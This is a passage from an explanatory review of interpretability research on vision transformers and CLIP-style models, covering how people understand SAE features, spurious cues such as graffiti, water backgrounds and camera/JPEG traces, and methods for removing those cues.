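The suggestion fits poorly with their claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated. If incomprehensible features made models capable, more capable models should be harder to understand. In their comparison, CLIP is no better at classifying ImageNet than the label-trained ViT-B, yet its click score is 6 points lower. Showing that a feature is superhuman would require evidence that people can't understand it even after long study, that it isn't an artefact of the SAE, and that removing it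 makes the model worse at something it does better than people.

People may fail to locate a feature for more ordinary reasons. A latent that responds mostly to outlier tokens could have a simple meaning, such as "indoor scene", and still give a heatmap with no obvious place to click. Participants also saw only nine photographs for each feature, and an expert with hundreds might recognise more features.

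Colin and colleagues conclude that models have to be explicitly designed for interpretability, because making them more capable won't also make them interpretable. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre add that researchers can't infer whether people understand a model and have to measure it by testing people who don't already expect a particular answer. The case for measuring is strong, given how confident participants were about DINOv2.

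The case for explicit design is weaker, because every model in the study scored well above 50 per cent on clicks and none was trained to be interpretable. If the average brightness again falls at the 70th percentile, DINOv2's median score of 71 corresponds to a click on a spot brighter than about 83 per cent of the picture, and the label-trained ViT-B's score of 86 corresponds to one brighter than about 92 per cent. Descriptions were also better than chance for every model. People may have succeeded partly by clicking on or naming the main object, but the differences between models suggest that they also learned something about the features.

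The label-trained ViT-B also did about as well as the version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on human judgments, even though it had no such fine-tuning. Ordinary training can therefore produce features that people understand fairly well, at least in the last layer and for categories people have already named. More capable models won't necessarily have more of these features, and anyone who wants a capable model with understandable features may have to train for both.

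## Features that are readable but spurious

Pictures of freight trains often show graffiti. A classifier trained on them may develop a graffiti feature that anyone could recognise, and use it to tell freight cars from passenger cars. The feature is spurious because graffiti predicts the answer in the training pictures but isn't part of what makes something a freight car, so the classifier may fail on one without graffiti.

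This is an objection to two claims that often accompany the first two views: that the features a ViT learns are the right ones for its task, and that the model uses them for the right reasons. A clean graffiti feature refutes both claims for any classifier that relies on it. But it supports the claim that the representation decomposes, because graffiti has its own part of the representation. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. A feature for a photograph's setting is spurious for naming birds but useful for working out the photograph's location.

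Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet (2022) and a large search by Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) looked for spurious features in ImageNet classifiers, and the second reported that classifiers used graffiti to recognise freight cars. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) later found that a linear classifier trained on features from a Large DINOv3 ViT used the same cue.

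### A latent named "waterbird"

A spurious feature can be easy to read and still be mislabeled. Suppose a collection has 1,000 bird photographs, and one latent responds only to water.

| Picture | Number | Water latent fires | A true waterbird latent would fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0 | 0 |

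Of the 500 pictures that activate the latent, 450 show waterbirds. If its ten strongest pictures are a random draw from these, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten show waterbirds ($0.9^{10}$), in which case a researcher would probably name the latent "waterbird". Comparing the latent with the bird labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it detects waterbirds with a precision and recall of 0.9. A classifier that used only this latent would be right 90 per cent of the time but wrong on all 100 pictures where the bird and the background don't match. For this reason, researchers often report accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst (worst-group accuracy), which is zero for this classifier.

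Only the 100 mismatched pictures can distinguish the two names, so the choice of collection matters. It mattered in a different way for the DINOv2 latent that seemed to detect Brazil until Stevens and colleagues looked at its top images in ImageNet.

Even a correctly named latent may have nothing to do with a classifier's decision. When Bender and colleagues looked for the most active latent in pictures of freight and passenger cars, they found one for trains, which can't help to tell the two apart. They therefore ranked latents by their effect on the classifier. They used a public SAE with 6,144 latents, trained on CLIP's features, and proceeded in four steps:

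1. Approximate the classifier's score as a weighted sum of a few latents.
2. For each picture, move one of those latents to the highest or lowest value it takes in real images.
3. Have an image generator draw the edited vector as a new picture.
4. Give the new picture to the real classifier, and count a "verified flip" if its answer changes and the latent has moved in the intended direction.

The latent for tracks had 40 verified flips, and the one for graffiti had slightly fewer. The pictures showed that some of the latents' automatic names were wrong. Latents called "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The "tracks" latent responded to a view down a receding track, not to rails in general, and the classifier labeled such a view a freight car even when there was no car in it.

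As a check, Bender and colleagues planted a spurious feature by filtering the training pictures so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat" instead of "lifeboat". The water-jet latent ranked first, with 92 verified flips. Editing a latent named "hertfordshire" pushed 309 vectors across the approximate classifier's boundary, which made it look almost as important, but only four of those edits led to verified flips. A low count is weaker evidence than a high one, though, because the generator may have failed to render the change.

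### Cues that pass from one model to the next

Models trained without labels can still learn spurious features. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in several of these models. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

In one test, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using vectors from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. All the positive X-rays came from one collection, hosted on GitHub, and most of the negative ones came from another. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. It classified all 45 negative test images from the second collection correctly, but wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 negative test images from GitHub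 as positive.

To find the reason, the researchers used BiLRP, a method that traces the similarity of two images back to pairs of regions. The similarity is a dot product, a sum over the coordinates $k$ of the two vectors. An attribution method called LRP divides each coordinate among the regions of its image, and BiLRP multiplies the two divisions:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')) .$$

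Suppose one coordinate is 2 for both X-rays, with 1.5 coming from a printed annotation and 0.5 from the lungs in each. This coordinate adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the similarity. The two annotations account for 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 of that, and the two pairs of lungs for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining 1.5 comes from pairing the annotation in each image with the lungs in the other. For the pairs of COVID X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues show, the similarity came from text printed on both images.

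The classifier's training data, as well as PubMedCLIP, could have caused the false alarms. About 94 per cent of the negative training X-rays came from the second collection, so any classifier could have done well by learning to tell the collections apart. Two tests on ImageNet pictures are cleaner. In one, a classifier had to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the researchers then added a logo to every test picture. In the other, it had to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, and the researchers then kept only the pictures that also showed people.

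| Training of the image model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (captions) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR (matching views) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins (matching views) | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The training objective seems to affect which spurious cues harm a model. CLIP learns to match pictures to their captions, which text in the picture often helps with, and it was the only model much affected by the logo. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of one image. A person holding up a fish in the middle of a picture will appear in most crops, so representing the person is enough to match them. Pictures with people may be harder in general, since the label-trained model also lost 2 points on them, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost more, at 3.6 and 7.5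 points.

Any classifier built on these vectors can inherit the problem, so repairing the image model makes more sense than repairing each classifier. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, with no loss on the original pictures. All these image models were convolutional ResNet-50s. DINO also learns by matching crops, so a DINO ViT might have the same weakness with people in the middle of the picture, but this experiment doesn't test that.

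### Traces of the camera

Some spurious cues are invisible to people. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*) tested whether 47 image models, 31 of them ViTs, encode traces of the camera that took a photograph and of later processing, such as JPEG compression.

To test for traces of image processing, researchers saved ImageNet pictures with one of six JPEG settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from a model's frozen vectors. Chance accuracy was 17 per cent. With some models trained on captioned images, the classifier exceeded 80 per cent, and it did as well at detecting sharpening and resizing. Accuracy was generally lowest with models trained only on images, such as DINO and DINOv2. It was highest for every kind of processing with a ConvNeXt trained on captioned images, so these traces are not unique to ViTs.

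It is harder to test whether a model can tell which camera took a photograph, because people use different cameras for different subjects. A model might seem to recognise a camera when it only recognises birds. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95 per cent of each photograph, which left too little for the models to identify objects, and used different photographers for training and testing. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. Every caption-trained model exceeded 20 per cent and some passed 30, but no model trained only on images reached 30.

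These traces can also affect which images a model treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues checked whether an uncovered photograph's ten nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera, either a smartphone or another kind. In a Large CLIP model, 70 per cent of the neighbours were, compared with 54 per cent in a Large DINOv2 model and 53 per cent in a Huge label-trained ViT.

To find out when the traces change predictions, the researchers classified each test picture by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training pictures. They varied the processing in several ways:

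- If every training picture has different processing from the test picture, or the processing is random, accuracy is usually only slightly lower than when all pictures match.
- If only the pictures of the right class share the test picture's processing, the trace helps.
- If only the pictures of the wrong classes share it, the trace hurts.

The last two arrangements changed accuracy substantially for some models, especially those trained on captions. JPEG compression had the largest effect, while the interpolation method used in resizing had very little. A trace therefore does the most damage when it correlates with the answer, and a standard robustness test that processes every image the same way would not detect this.

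The extreme arrangements are artificial, but a test with real cameras had a similar result. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find the other photograph of the same thing. One model was almost always right when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but its accuracy fell below 85 per cent when they came from the same type as the query. Every model did worse in the second case, and the drop was largest for caption-trained models.

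### Why models learn camera traces

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to correlations in the training data. In a large set of captioned web images, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A model trained to match images with captions can lower its loss by detecting the effects of a long focal length.

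They tested this by assigning one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. Each training picture received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. As $p$ increased, networks became better at identifying JPEG settings, and the settings interfered more with their predictions. Small and Base ViTs behaved much like the ResNet-50 used in the main experiment. In a plot of the vectors at $p$ = 1, two example classes were almost completely mixed, while pictures with different JPEG settings were clearly separated.

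Stojnić and colleagues also trained models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with the subject. Stronger correlations made camera type interfere more with finding the right object, including in a Small ViT. This test was more realistic because the researchers only selected images, without altering them.

The training objective also matters. DINO-style training blurs its image crops and changes their colours, which destroys much of the pixel-level evidence of which camera took the image. When Ramos and colleagues added similar changes to the training of a Base CLIP model, it retained much less information about image processing and somewhat less about cameras. But these changes can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP is trained without such strong changes and still retains less information about JPEG settings than some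 other caption-trained models. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute spurious features in unlabelled training more to the learning method than to the data, while Stojnić and colleagues emphasise the data. The two explanations are compatible, since the method determines which of the cues available in the data help during training.

Camera traces are less clearly readable than graffiti. A linear classifier can find them, but that shows only that the information is present. When Stojnić and colleagues made JPEG settings predict the class, networks also became better at detecting resizing, camera makers and lens apertures. This suggests a general sensitivity to fine pixel patterns rather than a separate part for each property. An SAE might find a latent for JPEG compression, but a person looking at its top images would probably not see what they have in common.

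### Removing the background

If a model represents a spurious cue in a separate component, researchers can remove that component. The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman et al.) removed the attention heads associated with the background from CLIP, and worst-group accuracy rose from 48 to 73 per cent without retraining. This is good evidence that CLIP represents the background and the bird at least partly separately, because removing components that represented both would have damaged bird recognition too.

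The same approach works in models without a text encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* chose the ten components of each model most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each one's output with its average over the dataset. Both worst-group accuracy and average accuracy increased in every model tested.

However, a repair can lower average accuracy on data with the old correlation, even if the model now works better elsewhere. Suppose a classifier that relies on water is right on every matched picture in the invented collection of 1,000 photographs and wrong on every mismatched one. After the repair, it uses only the bird and is right 85 per cent of the time in every group. Its accuracy on the invented collection falls from 90 to 85 per cent, but on a collection with equal numbers in each group it rises from 50 to 85 per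 cent.

Removing heads also discards information that a different task may need, such as identifying a photograph's location. It removes only what those heads add directly to the final vector. Other heads may still carry information about water, and after the removal, CLIP misclassified more than a quarter of the pictures in the worst group.

Someone also has to know which cue to look for and which heads represent it. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, automated the choice of heads. Their method uses only pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds, and finds the head that contributes most to CLIP's choice between the two classes in each picture. It then compares how often each head comes first among CLIP's wrong answers and among its right ones:

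$$V_S = \sigma(V_{\text{wrong}} - V_{\text{right}}),$$

where $\sigma$ discards negative and very small values. If a head comes first in 40 per cent of the errors but only 10 per cent of the right answers, it scores 0.3 and is probably a background head. Swapping the two terms identifies heads that help to recognise the bird, and the method strengthens these after replacing the background heads' outputs with their averages. Yeo and colleagues report a gain of more than 50 per cent in worst-group accuracy over other methods that don't retrain the model. Their method needs to know the background of each picture used to choose the heads, although CLIP's own guesses can replace human labels.

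### When the cue has no part of its own

Removing a cue is much harder if the network encodes it together with the object. Suppose a network has one unit for "waterbird on water" and no other unit for birds or backgrounds. The unit has a single meaning, but deleting it removes the evidence for both the bird and the water.

A probe can help distinguish a fused unit from a separate direction for water. The fused unit is inactive for a landbird on either water or land, so a probe that reads only this unit can't distinguish those two pictures. If a probe trained on equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background can detect water behind both kinds of bird, the network must also represent water in some other way.

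Yeo and colleagues found that some attention heads in CLIP represent the association between a bird and its background instead of either one alone. CLIP also has heads for backgrounds, so the two are not completely fused. But removing the background heads may leave some of the association in place, and removing the association heads could also remove useful information about birds.

The SAE can also create a fused latent. Suppose a model stores "waterbird" as (1, 0) and "water" as (0, 1), so that a waterbird on water is (1, 1). If the SAE uses one latent for each, its sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If it uses a single latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71), the penalty is proportional to 1.41. When most waterbirds are on water, a latent for the combination therefore lowers the SAE's penalty, even though the model represents the two separately. A latent labeled "waterbird" might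 then respond most strongly to waterbirds on water, and deleting it would damage the bird classifier for reasons that have little to do with how the ViT represents birds.

A single spurious cue can also have several parts. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier for blond hair on vectors from a Large CLIP model, using pictures in which hair colour was almost perfectly correlated with sex. They then removed the direction for sex from the vectors and retrained the classifier. This eliminated only 22.6 per cent of the remaining error on balanced data. They attribute this to foundation models spreading a concept over redundant directions. If a vector stores sex in two coordinates and the repair deletes only one, the new classifier can use the other.

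The repair would also fail if CLIP encoded sex in a single direction and the researchers had estimated that direction imperfectly. If the cosine similarity between the true direction and the removed one is 0.9, a component of the true direction with length $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ remains. The new classifier can give this component 2.3 times as much weight and recover the whole signal, apart from any noise. The result therefore shows that deleting one direction isn't enough, but it doesn't show that CLIP splits the concept across several directions.

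### Repairing the classifier instead of the features

Bender and colleagues had more success by adding training pictures. They edited one direction at a time and used the image generator to render each result. If an edit changed the classifier's answer by altering only a spurious feature, they added the new picture to the training set with its original label. For blond hair, this eliminated 70.6 per cent of the remaining error, about three times as much as removing the direction for sex. The directions came from labelled attributes, but the procedure also works with SAE latents.

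Correcting the water jet feature raised the fireboat classifier's accuracy from 95.5 to 98.1 per cent, averaged over the four combinations of boat and water jet. Most of the gain came on pictures without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent, as one would expect if the classifier had been relying on the jet. For the freight car classifier, correcting the tracks feature raised the average from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. This is weak evidence, since the original classifier made only two errors on the 45 test pictures with tracks.

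The method needs someone to decide which directions are spurious, and the first author did this for the ImageNet tasks. It also needs a good image generator, and some of the edits for tracks in those tasks redrew the whole scene. DINOv3 itself doesn't change, so a new classifier trained on its features could learn to rely on tracks again.

Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, also found and reduced spurious behaviour caused by data artefacts in several kinds of network, including ViTs. They used four medical datasets, so these repairs aren't limited to images of birds and trains.

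Stojnić and colleagues reduced the influence of camera traces without first finding a separate part of the representation that encodes them. They added a linear layer after the frozen model and trained it against a classifier. The classifier was trained to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and the layer was trained to prevent this while keeping the vectors close to the originals. In CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and other models, this reduced the effect of JPEG settings on predictions. It also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type, although the layer was trained only on JPEG settings.

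The table gives results for a ResNet-50, the only network trained with both the layer and stronger colour changes and blurring. Interference is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the arrangement where the JPEG setting helps and the one where it hurts.

| Repair | JPEG setting identified | Interference from JPEG | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 78.2% |
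| Stronger changes in training | 30.7% | 1.4 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 76.5% |

With both repairs, the interference nearly disappears, and accuracy falls by 1.7 points. Some information about the JPEG setting remains, because it can still be predicted more often than the 17 per cent expected from guessing. In tests on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches, the added layer often helped the models most sensitive to camera traces but sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Networks more sensitive to these traces were also better at telling generated images from real photographs, so a model repaired for object recognition may be worse at detecting fakes.
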